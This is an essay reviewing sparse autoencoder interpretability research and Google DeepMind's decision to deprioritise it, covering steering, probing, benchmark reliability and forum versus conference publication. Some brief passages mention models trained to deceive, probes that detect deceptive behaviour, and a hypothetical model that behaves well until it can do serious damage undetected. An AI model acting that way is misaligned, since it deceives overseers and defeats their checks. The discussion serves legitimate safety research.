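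In a larger study, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable SAEs are also more useful. For *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, they trained 90 SAEs on three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE for interpretability (using automated descriptions) and for steering, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of SAEs, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none.

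The correlation coefficient between an SAE's interpretability and its usefulness for steering was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, for the sparsest SAEs, which had an L0 of about 50. At an L0 of about 520 it was −0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

Wang, Hu and colleagues then kept only the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next word. This raised the average steering score on Gemma 2 9B from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 for the output-score method. Scores more than doubled on the two smaller models. But after this selection, the correlation coefficient between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Good descriptions of an SAE's latents can still help people understand a model, but they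 are a poor guide to which SAE will steer it best.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking latents and found that, with all of them, adding more of the top-ranked latents didn't consistently improve steering. Beyond some point, latents with little or even negative effect outweighed the useful ones.

In *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen reported the best result for SAEs so far. They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They measured how often each latent fired in each post, matched latents to the tags they predicted best, and kept the 50 best matches. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and matched it for several of the forums.

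However, the LoRA score came from the original benchmark's concepts, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not run LoRA on their own tags. Prompting also improved with the new tags, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Prompting remained ahead of SAEs overall. Jørgensen and Hansen noted that prompting is a hard baseline to match because models are trained to follow prompts. They described steering as controlled damage to the model and thought it was more useful in research, as a way to confirm that a latent has the meaning people give it.

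### Unlearning and a niche coding task

Before their study, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers showing that SAEs did not help with a practical task. In one, Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Google DeepMind's Arthur Conmy tried to make a model forget knowledge about bioweapons by fixing the values of related SAE latents. This was less effective than existing unlearning methods. In the other, Maheep Chaudhary and Atticus Geiger found that individual neurons were better than SAE latents at separating facts about geography.

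The positive results were also few. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues tried to stop a model from using regular expressions (compact patterns for searching text) when it wrote code. Removing the effect of SAE latents worked better than the baselines when there was little labelled data. Other researchers used SAEs to find and remove bias in classifiers, and to identify unwanted features in a model that predicts human preferences. Kantamneni and colleagues called these results promising, but noted that each examined a single example in detail and that the baselines varied in rigour.

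SAEs have the best chance on tasks like the coding one, where there are few labelled examples for training a probe or a steering vector but a suitable latent may already exist. This advantage would shrink as examples became cheaper to collect. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each of their synthetic examples.

### Partly random SAEs

A high score doesn't show that an SAE has learned anything real if a dictionary of random directions would score equally well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs with some parts kept at or near their random initial values. One version froze the decoder's directions. A second, called "soft-frozen", let each direction move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A third froze the encoder's weights, so training could adjust only the thresholds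 and the decoder.

The researchers trained these and ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents each, and compared them on standard measures. One of these is causal editing, in which they used the latents to change one fact about a subject and leave the others alone. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still write that people there speak French. All the scores below are out of 1:

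| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | | about 30% of latents above 0.7 |
| Probing with one latent (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Causal editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 (at 160) |

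BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of on each token.

The probing result is the most damaging, because SAEs with a fully random decoder matched ordinarily trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues suggested that, with tens of thousands of latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance. One-latent probing scores are therefore weaker evidence of what an SAE has learned than researchers had assumed.

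The other close matches come mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is far from fully random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 determined by training. The versions with a fully random part were clearly worse at reconstruction and editing, so ordinary training does achieve something, but the standard scores only partly measure it. The researchers presented their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

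### Missing concepts, poor sensitivity and absorption

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of the features. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. The SAEs they trained had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and an L0 of 20.

All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. An SAE with a good reconstruction score may therefore still miss a rare but dangerous concept that someone hopes to find. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike concepts in language, but the researchers argued that more realistic data would only make the task harder.

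Even when an SAE has a latent for a concept, the latent may fail to fire on many examples of it. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues tried to detect whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room". A latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary test sentences, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English phrase and did not fire on the French one.

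They also tried removing latents that a language model judged irrelevant to the task. On this dataset and one other, keeping only the most relevant of eight latents raised AUROC on the altered texts by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were far smaller than the drop in AUROC caused by altering the texts, so irrelevant latents were not the main reason the probes failed.

Feature absorption happens because training rewards sparsity. If the direction of an SAE's "snake" latent also includes "begins with S", the SAE can represent "snake" with one active latent instead of two, so the latent for words beginning with S stays inactive. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse because they have more latents for specific concepts.

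Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and colleagues, including Nanda, designed Matryoshka SAEs to prevent this. A Matryoshka SAE is a set of nested dictionaries trained together, for example the first 1,000 latents, the first 10,000 and all of them. Each dictionary must rebuild the activation using only its own latents. If the smallest dictionary contains the latent for words beginning with S but not the snake latent, it has to represent "snake" using the S latent, so training encourages the S latent to keep firing on that word.

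Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption but had slightly worse reconstruction. Their effect on other problems is less clear. In the artificial test, they recovered a few more moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones, and found only 7% to 9% of the features overall. Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes built from eight SAE designs, from the original ReLU version of 2023 to Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

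### Can the benchmarks tell SAEs apart?

Part of the difficulty is that the tests are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the most widely used collection. One test removes the latents most important for recognising one category, such as a profession, and checks whether the others are unaffected. With 50 latents removed, the average score was 0.094, but scores from single runs would have to differ by 0.083 before a researcher could be confident that one SAE was better than another.

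With 500 latents removed, scores on this test and on a similar one for removing bias fell as the SAEs trained longer, which would mean that an untrained SAE was better than a trained one. Chanin concluded that researchers should not use either test to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests could separate very different designs to varying degrees, but were much less useful for similar ones. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with different numbers of nested dictionaries, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures confidently distinguished the versions, and four of those were basic measures of reconstruction. On several others, a different version scored best in each of the three training runs. A small improvement from a new design may therefore be luck. Chanin did not audit the test for absorption, so the main advantage of Matryoshka SAEs does not depend on these results.

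The most reliable of the six was a probing test that used Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. When Chanin reran it on the same SAE with different random seeds, the scores varied by only about 0.2%.

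## Does the evidence support the decision to deprioritise?

The team made its decision in March 2025, before researchers published the better steering results, the tests of partly random SAEs or the audit of the benchmarks. The decision was also narrower than "deprioritising" might suggest.

### What the team decided

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give less priority to fundamental SAE research, which aims to understand and improve SAEs, and would explore other areas at least in the short term. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability, but they would keep them as one of their tools, and they did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them. They took the same view of transcoders and crosscoders, which apply the same sparse approach to a model's computations or to several layers at once. They also speculated that the field was "somewhat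 over invested" in SAEs.

The DeepMind team would consider returning to SAEs if they found an important and tractable research direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main defects. They found it very hard to tell which flaws were fundamental and which were fixable, so they made no confident predictions about future SAEs.

Smith and colleagues advised people who continued working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They recommended taking a known defect, working out its cause, changing the method and checking that the defect has shrunk, and gave Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. They also wanted SAEs that take fewer resources to train, since some loss of quality may be acceptable if an SAE is only a rough tool. The team itself planned to study how training changes a model, as well as models that researchers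 deliberately train to deceive and models that reason at length before answering.

### How the team reached its decision

The argument assumes that if SAEs will eventually help with something as hard as detecting a deceptive model, they should already let people do something new. The team later generalised this demand in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which recommends checking research against proxy tasks. Sam Marks, who wrote the most detailed criticism of the March post, shared the assumption. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* (2025), Marks argued that interpretability researchers should show that their methods outperform other methods in a fair comparison, because otherwise their insights may be illusory. His example was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They looked just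 as convincing when researchers applied them to an untrained network.

The team ran the harmful-intent experiment to try to find something new that SAEs could do. Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening, but not enough on its own to change course. They also considered negative results from other studies on probing, unlearning and steering. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also just found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. Most of the clear successes of SAEs involved simple concepts, such as regular expressions. Smith and colleagues saw some promise elsewhere, including in unlearning in image generators, auditing models and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text. But they thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases of them beating baselines should not be so hard to find. Known defects, such as feature absorption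 and latents that miss many examples of their concept, made them more pessimistic.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how several weak results can add up. Suppose a researcher thinks SAEs are equally likely to be a big step forward or a modest tool. If they are a big step forward, they will lose to baselines on 40% of well-chosen tasks, and if they are a modest tool, on 80%. Each loss then halves the odds that they are a big step forward, because 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. One loss lowers that probability from 50% to 33%, which is weak grounds for reorganising a team. Four independent losses lower it to about 6%.

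The real losses were not fully independent. The team's experiment, the 113-dataset probing study and *AxBench* all relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs. The team was also involved in some of the other work, as Conmy co-wrote the unlearning paper and the probing study came out of Nanda's stream at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers. If the four losses count as only two independent ones, the probability falls to 20% instead of 6%. Bias towards a negative result seems unlikely, though. The team had invested heavily in SAEs, and Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that they had really wanted SAEs to win.

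The lack of successes is weaker evidence for deprioritising SAEs than the cases where they did worse than baselines, because researchers had run few tests that could have shown a success. Kantamneni and colleagues pointed out that few studies had rigorously compared SAEs with standard baselines, and that most had measured reconstruction instead.

The calculation also assumes that good SAEs would lose less often than mediocre ones. If both would lose a particular comparison 80% of the time, a loss doesn't change the odds. Several critics thought good and mediocre SAEs would be equally likely to lose at sparse probing.

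### Would a perfect SAE have won?

A commenter on the March post argued that the comparison favoured linear probes. The researchers had started from a human-defined concept, collected clean labelled examples and looked for the concept in the model. The commenter called a linear probe "in some sense the optimal tool" for that job. An SAE loses some of the information in an activation, and its latents are nearly linear functions of what remains, so a probe on the latents can learn only some of what a probe on the activation can.

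This is slightly too strong, because latents have thresholds, so a probe that combines them can represent some patterns that no linear probe on the model's activations can. A linear probe is also optimal only for data like its training data, and the team had hoped that SAE probes would do better on new kinds of prompt.

The commenter had an answer to that hope as well. Suppose the model has its own concept of harmful intent, which correlates at 0.98 with the one behind the benchmark's labels. A sparse probe might pick up the model's concept and make errors wherever the two differ. The commenter argued that interpretability researchers should want the model's concept, just as a general whose foreign troops have a slightly different idea of honour can better predict what they will do by understanding their idea, even if the general would prefer them to have another. The commenter thought a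 fairer test would use SAEs to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Marks made a related objection in an exchange on X, which he copied into the comments. Nanda had described three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find things nobody was looking for, represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely. Nanda thought the experiment tested the last two, because a crisp and complete breakdown should have done better on unfamiliar data. Marks did not expect sparse probes to generalise much better than dense ones, even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into understandable latents. He thought the experiment instead tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts.

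A toy case supports Marks. Suppose each harmful prompt is about one of 40 equally common topics, such as weapons or fraud, and a perfect SAE has one latent for each topic. A probe with 20 latents catches half the harmful prompts and can't distinguish the other half from harmless ones, so its AUROC is 0.75. A dense probe can add up all 40 directions and catch every harmful prompt. In the real experiment, about 20 latents were enough for the training prompts, but they may not cover a different collection of harmful requests.

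Smith and colleagues had largely conceded this point in the post. Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of the reasons he changed his mind, though the most emotionally salient, and that the team disagreed about how much weight to give it. He still counted it against SAEs because, if the case for them is practical, they should help with tasks that people care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

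Nanda's reply holds if SAEs are judged as tools for building classifiers. If the question is whether SAEs describe the model well, the sparse probes provide little evidence, and Marks and the commenter are right. The probes on the SAE's reconstructions are better evidence. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so probes on its reconstructions would do as well as probes on the original activations. Probes on the actual SAEs' reconstructions did worse on OOD data, which is a real but fairly small defect.

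### Are SAEs the problem, or interpretability?

Marks's second objection would make the conclusion broader. He thought that the team had blamed SAEs for some results that should lower people's expectations of interpretability as a whole. He sorted the evidence by what had gone wrong:

| Evidence | Example | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs fail on their own terms | Poor reconstruction, latents without a crisp meaning | SAEs |
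| An obvious method from outside interpretability wins | A linear probe beats SAE probes at classification | Interpretability as a whole |
| A new baseline from outside interpretability matches an SAE result | Searching a model's training data by meaning, to discover what researchers had secretly trained it to do | Almost entirely interpretability as a whole |
| Another interpretability method matches an SAE result | Linear probes also reveal spurious correlations | Mostly SAEs, since other interpretability methods gain the credit |

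Linear probes appear on both sides because Marks counts a probe as interpretability only if someone uses its direction to understand the model. He treats a probe that just outputs a score as ordinary machine learning. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* (2025), he turned this into a rule of thumb that if people can easily detect a problem from a model's inputs and outputs, standard training methods will probably solve it better than interpretability. The harmful-intent task, with thousands of labelled prompts, is that kind of problem, so by his rule SAEs would probably do worse than standard methods.

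Two members of the team largely agreed. Conmy wrote that he had become more pessimistic about interpretability in general and had mostly moved to other work on model internals and to evaluations. He also thought SAEs were still underperforming relative to the field's investment. Senthooran Rajamanoharan accepted that simple methods, including ones that don't use the model's internals, often explain a model's behaviour well enough. He still considered interpretability worthwhile because he thought this might stop being true in future. He also acknowledged that the team might have chosen its tasks badly.

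Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, cited Google DeepMind's decision in a broader criticism, which *SAE vs. RepE* quotes at length. He suggested that a model's operations may not rest on a neat set of human-understandable concepts. Smith and colleagues were also unsure whether "true concepts" exist, but they still considered it crucial to interpret the concepts in a model's activations.

Marks's accounting changes how to interpret the probing result more than it changes the case for deprioritising SAEs. The defects in the first row still count against SAEs. The team's new projects, on deception and on how training changes a model, also fit his advice fairly well, because labelled examples of what researchers are looking for are often hard to get in those areas.

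### What if the value is in discovery?

Tom McGrath objected that the team was judging SAEs by the wrong purpose. MATS's *Thomas McGrath* describes him as chief scientist and co-founder of Goodfire, an interpretability startup, and a former DeepMind researcher who left in late 2023. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models" instead of SAEs because his company cared about the goal, not a particular method. He was excited about these models because they learn without labels, which he called the only way to learn something new. A test that starts with a labelled concept can't measure whether a model has learned something new.

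Nanda agreed that SAEs were still promising for finding unexpected things, but called this a weaker claim than the original hopes and said that the team had tested the other hopes. He thought that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses. He leaned towards making this the field's central focus, though he saw good arguments on both sides. McGrath's objection therefore doesn't change the team's main conclusion about discovery, which was not negative. Smith and colleagues had said that they were particularly excited about using SAEs to debug mysterious behaviour.

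SAEs may not be the best way to discover things. Rajamanoharan compared them to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but sometimes draw boundaries in odd places or leave things out. He wrote that once a researcher has a hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably give better results. He was also unsure whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than techniques that don't need access to the model's internals, or techniques that don't need expensive training.

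The probing study gives some evidence in both directions. Kantamneni and colleagues eventually used ordinary probes to match what SAEs had revealed about flawed datasets. But SAEs made the work considerably easier, partly because researchers could look up latents on Neuronpedia, a website that displays them. Kantamneni and colleagues also expected their simpler method to fail on some datasets, such as those where the spurious pattern was only the second or third most important one. A benchmark that gave people a lot of interpretability work and little time might therefore favour SAEs. Goodfire itself later moved from SAEs to studying geometric structure in models, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, the notes to a March 2026 podcast with McGrath. This is consistent with his lack of attachment to SAEs.

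Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He thought more of the value lay in overseeing how a model reaches its answers when no data can isolate the unwanted reasoning. For example, if a hospital has pneumonia X-rays from one site and healthy X-rays from another, a classifier might learn to recognise the site instead of the disease. Collecting better data could mean moving sick patients. If a person could find the parts of the model that respond to the site and switch them off, the classifier would have to rely on signs of the disease.

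Marks and colleagues had tried this with SAEs on short professional biographies. In their training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, and their method, called SHIFT, removed latents that seemed to concern gender. It worked without any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Marks considered tests like this a fair use of interpretability, unlike limiting a probe to a few latents. But another researcher then got similar results by deleting gendered words from the biographies before training. Marks accepted the criticism and said he would worry that SHIFT was just an elaborate form of word deletion until someone found a task where deletion failed and SHIFT succeeded.

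One reader also doubted that the problem would arise in practice, since anyone willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could use that effort to create better data instead. Marks later listed harder cases, such as a model that behaves well only until it is sure it can do serious damage. There may be no test input that reveals such a model, because it can wait for evidence that researchers can't fake. These cases are a good reason to keep testing SAEs on tasks without suitable labels, but in March 2025 they were not examples of SAEs outperforming other methods.

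### Was the field over-invested?

The team's claim about over-investment depends on what people had hoped SAEs would do. Smith and colleagues argued that the large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs could transform everything else researchers want to do with interpretability. As that became less likely, the case for investing so much in them weakened.

Marks had treated SAEs as a clustering method with some connection to the model's internal mechanisms, and had never hoped to use them for enumerative safety. But after reading Rajamanoharan's reply, he conceded that the many people who had hoped for this "probably do have a big update to make", and said he should have emphasised this more.

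That concession supports the team's judgement about the ambitious hopes without relying on the disputed probing experiment. Absorption, missing concepts and imperfect reconstruction are enough to show that the SAEs of early 2025 were far from a complete account of a model. The "over-invested" claim is less well supported. The team presented it as speculation and did not estimate how much effort researchers were putting into SAEs or how much they would gain by working on something else. Kantamneni and colleagues were also reluctant to tell people to stop. They noted that many scientific advances took years to prove useful, and thought it reasonable to keep working on an ambitious version of SAEs, provided that researchers did not confuse this with believing that current SAEs work well.

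## Why were the results published on a forum and not at a conference?

The team published the harmful-intent experiment, like most of the April 2024 snippets, as a forum post without peer review. It explained this choice only briefly, but the posts suggest further reasons.

### The reasons the team gave

In April 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that the snippets "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper" and that it hoped to develop the more promising ones into rigorous papers later. The team was not willing to stake its reputation on them, but it tried to give its confidence in each result and the evidence behind it so that readers could judge for themselves. Some of the ideas did reach papers. The Gated SAE paper, published the same month, included the finding that less sparse SAEs have better dictionaries, and Nanda later co-wrote the paper on building dictionaries using matching pursuit.

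The reason in March 2025 was slightly different. Smith and colleagues did not think the new snippets were a good fit for a paper, but thought other researchers might benefit from seeing them in a less formal form. This time they did not say that papers might follow, which makes sense because the team was about to work on something else. The team had not fully tested the penalty on frequent latents, and one of the researchers wrote in the comments that "we thought it better to release it than not", so for that snippet, at least, the realistic alternative to a forum post was to publish nothing.

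Lewis Smith wrote up his failed attempt to compress Tracr programs because other people were likely to try the same thing and could waste effort if he published nothing. The March post can save researchers effort in the same way, because it lists several variations on finetuning that made no clear difference.

The Google DeepMind team took the format from Anthropic, whose monthly updates it called excellent. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) is a set of short notes by the company's interpretability researchers, each published under its writers' names. The researchers expected to publish more about some of the topics. Others were minor points they were "unlikely to ever write a paper about". They asked readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. Google DeepMind used the same comparison a year later.

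That edition came out a few months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. In it, Anthropic's researchers described their plan to extract features from a model's activations with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. They hoped either to find superposition in real models or to learn that the approach was poor. One worry they listed was that SAEs were more fragile and sensitive to training settings than other dictionary learning methods. Other groups could therefore read about these doubts before Anthropic had a result to publish.

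Later editions contain similar admissions. In April 2024, Anthropic described its new recipe for training SAEs and said that it had not tested every choice separately and that some parts were probably unnecessary. Anthropic's June 2026 edition still opens with the same request to readers.

Anthropic publishes its updates on its own website, where it sometimes collects comments on its papers. Google DeepMind used a similar format but posted on public forums, where anyone, including researchers at rival companies, can reply directly below the text.

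### Reasons the team did not give

The team did not say why the March material was a poor fit for a paper, so the following reasons are inferences.

The evidence was probably too thin for a conference paper. The harmful-intent experiment used one task, one model and one layer. Most comparisons between ways of training chat SAEs showed no statistically significant difference, and Smith and colleagues suspected their setup was very noisy. Reviewers would probably have asked for more datasets and at least one more model, which would have been a lot of extra work on a subject the team was leaving.

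The post also combines five separate snippets, by different combinations of people, on training chat SAEs, probing, cleaning datasets, averaging interpretability scores and penalising frequent latents. They came mostly out of one project, but a reader could accept any of them and reject the others. A paper normally needs one main argument, so the team would have had to drop some of the snippets or write several papers.

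The most widely discussed part of the post was a judgement about what to work on. It is harder for reviewers to check whether a team is right to change direction than whether an experiment supports a claim, especially when the team's reasons include other groups' results and its own experience of using the method. Even on a forum, Nanda found it hard to explain his overall change of mind at the same time as research that was only one of the reasons for it, as he wrote in an exchange that Marks copied into the comments.

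Some reviewed venues publish this kind of judgement. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a track for position papers, which argue for a view about what should be done and are reviewed for novelty, rigour and significance. But NeurIPS keeps this track separate from the ones for new results, so the team would have needed to split the post into an argument and an experiment, each weaker without the other.

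Speed may have mattered too. If a team thinks its field is putting too much effort into a method, other researchers benefit from hearing this early. Kantamneni and colleagues released their probing paper in February 2025, but the conference that published it did not take place until July. Journals can also be slow. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* audited *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers all year round, and found that the median decision came about six and a half weeks after the third review. A quarter of decisions took more than about eight weeks.

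Publishing on the forum mainly saved the team the work of turning the snippets into a paper. Speed doesn't explain why they wrote no paper at all, because researchers can put a preprint online as soon as they finish it, as Kantamneni and colleagues did.

Finally, the audience was small. In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide, 17 of them on its own team. Many of the people who needed the results already read the Alignment Forum or LessWrong, so a conference would have added few readers within the field. A conference would have been more useful for reaching machine learning researchers outside the field, who may not read either site.

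### A negative result that became a conference paper

The machine learning conference ICML published the probing study on 113 datasets in July 2025, although its conclusion was at least as discouraging for SAEs as the March post's. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who co-wrote the study, were on the Google DeepMind team. This is good evidence against the idea that the team used a forum because conferences wouldn't accept negative results.

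The study began as a forum post with the opposite conclusion. Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels did the first version during a two-week research sprint in Nanda's MATS stream. Nanda had proposed the project, and Rajamanoharan mentored them. Kantamneni and Engels used more than 60 datasets and concluded on LessWrong that SAE probes were a useful addition to a practitioner's toolkit. Across datasets and training sizes, SAE probes beat the baselines 27% of the time, and 35% of the time when there were fewer than 34 training examples. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, they beat the baselines on more than 40% of the datasets.

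These win rates were less useful than they looked. Suppose an SAE probe beats a linear probe by 0.02 on three datasets out of ten and loses by 0.02 on the other seven. Its win rate is 30%, but if a researcher can't tell in advance which three datasets suit it, using it on all ten lowers the average score by 0.008. Kantamneni and Engels had noticed part of this problem, finding that SAE probes had both their largest wins and their largest losses when training data was scarcest.

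For the paper, Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods without looking at the test data, and the advantages reported in the first version disappeared. They added a note to the top of the old post saying the results were now much more negative, and changed its optimistic title.

The paper contains a good deal that the March post lacks:

| | Smith and colleagues, harmful-intent experiment | Kantamneni and colleagues |
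|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 | 113 |
| Language models | Gemma 2 9B IT | Gemma 2 9B, with the main results repeated on Llama 3.1 8B |
| Baselines | Linear probe | Five methods, with ten settings tried for each |
| Test data | 1,014 validation and 3,850 OOD examples | 1,945 test examples per dataset on average, and never fewer than 100 |
| Uncertainty | Some remarks on which differences were not significant | 95% confidence intervals |
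| Reproducibility | Part of the OOD data is internal to Google | Public code |
| Advice on research strategy | Yes | Hardly any |

The last row shows an advantage of the post. The paper ends with the cautious statement that SAEs may still be useful for other tasks. Kantamneni and Engels gave their opinions about the future of SAE research in a separate forum post that accompanied the paper. Publishing both seems better than either format alone, because readers could check the evidence in the paper and argue about the opinions on the forum.

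The reversal is also the best evidence that the March experiment might have gained from being bigger and stricter. Within months, a bigger and stricter study had overturned the conclusion of a careful forum post by capable researchers. Similar work could have changed the harmful-intent result in either direction. With a harder test set, for example, the dense probe would not have been almost perfect, and the SAE probes could have beaten it or lost to it more clearly.

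One accepted paper shows only that a conference may accept a negative result if it is broad enough. It doesn't show that conferences treat negative results fairly, since readers don't see the rejected papers.

### Publication bias and the venues for negative results

Strong evidence from other sciences shows that negative results tend to go unpublished. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects some of the main figures. In one sample of psychology papers, 96% of ordinary articles reported positive results, compared with 44% of Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome. Much of the loss happens before peer review. In a set of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results.

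The evidence from machine learning is narrower. Lee cites one subfield where researchers have measured the bias directly, the use of machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 82 articles and found that 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and that 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. They concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning does worse.

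SAE research may have had the same publication bias on a smaller scale. Kantamneni and colleagues saw several of their own early gains disappear when they used better baselines, yet they knew of only two earlier studies with negative results. There may have been so few because of publication bias, or because few researchers had made such comparisons.

*Position* (2024), which urges machine learning researchers to embrace negative results, attributes the bias against them to gatekeeping and to incentives to produce positive findings. It mentions one regular exception, the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" workshop at NeurIPS, which showcases unexpected negative results. The harmful-intent experiment would have suited the workshop, since the team had expected SAE probes to do better on out-of-distribution data.

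The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP accepts several kinds of failure that closely match the March snippets. One is a flaw in an evaluation metric that makes comparisons between methods unfair, as Callum McDougall argued of the usual way of averaging interpretability scores. Another is a problem in how people collect or process data, especially widely used data, and the formatting differences between HarmBench and Alpaca that the question-mark latent exposed would qualify. Interpretability workshops were also an option, and one of the 2025 papers that defended high-frequency latents was a workshop paper.

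TMLR might have been the best fit for the main experiment. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, the most important question for reviewers is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the claims. If it doesn't, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claims. The other question is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. A paper that claimed only that SAE probes did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B would probably have met both criteria. That experiment alone would not have been enough evidence for the claim that SAEs are unlikely to transform interpretability.

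Journal papers can now also be presented at conferences. NeurIPS (2026) picked 88 for presentation in December 2026, including 64 from TMLR.

The most prominent change came too late for the team. In April 2026, NeurIPS (2026) asked authors submitting to its main track to choose a type of contribution, with "Negative Results" as one option. Papers in this category must meet a high bar for significance and originality, and their main contribution must be an understanding of the negative result. The March post might not have met the second requirement, because Smith and colleagues did not run the experiments that would have distinguished between their four possible explanations for the sparse probes' failure.

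Lee distinguishes three types of failure. Either the method was flawed, a sound experiment gave a negative answer, or it is impossible to tell which of these happened. The probing study belongs to the second type, which Lee considers almost always informative. The Tracr snippet belongs to the first, which Lee would publish only when the mistake is common enough that a warning would save others from repeating it. Smith's reason for writing up the snippet was similar.

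The harmful-intent experiment falls somewhere between the second and third types. The comparison was fair enough to show that these SAE probes lost on this task, but it can't show whether the cause was the SAEs, the limit on the number of latents, or the concept of harmful intent. A forum post is a reasonable place for an ambiguous result because readers can argue about the cause.

By March 2025, the team could probably have published at least the probing experiment in a peer-reviewed venue, so it's more likely that the team didn't think a paper was worth the effort than that it had nowhere to send one.

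### What the forum gave the team, and what it cost

The main benefit of publishing on a forum was quick criticism from people who knew the subject. Within days of the post, Sam Marks of Anthropic and Tom McGrath of Goodfire had both objected on X. Marks copied the exchange into the comments. In one reply, Arthur Conmy mentioned "today's progress" on cross-layer transcoders, a method related to SAEs that Anthropic's researchers presented that same week.

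The criticism was also better than authors usually get from anonymous reviewers. Marks questioned what the probing experiment could test and whether it supported its conclusion. Senthooran Rajamanoharan answered, and Marks then conceded a point about how much other researchers had hoped for from SAEs. Reviewers and authors sometimes change each other's minds, but other researchers rarely see it happen. Anyone can read this exchange and see which points each person conceded.

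A LessWrong moderator promoted the post to the site's curated selection. The moderator liked that it combined negative results with a change of direction, and thought the researchers had judged the size of that change well. Nanda had found this combination awkward to write, and a conference would have been more likely to treat it as a defect.

The comments varied in quality, however. A reader noticed that a caption put the JumpReLU results in the wrong row of a figure, but one person used the comments to promote an unrelated tool for structured debates. Nobody had the job of checking the whole text, and the published snippet on frequent latents still contained two "TODO" notes, one for a missing reference to the training data and one for a missing link to the appendix.

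Other mistakes matter more. The post gives two different accounts of how many latents a sparse probe needs, and the table of losses on SAE reconstructions has no unit listed. A reviewer would probably have asked about both.

Smith and colleagues' summary of the probing study is also out of date. They wrote that sparse probing had an advantage only when many labels were wrong, or possibly when data was scarce. That fits the first version of the study, on LessWrong, but in the paper, which came out a month before the March post, SAE probes had no meaningful advantage in either case. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the paper and the post, so this was probably an oversight. Correcting it would have slightly strengthened the case against SAEs.

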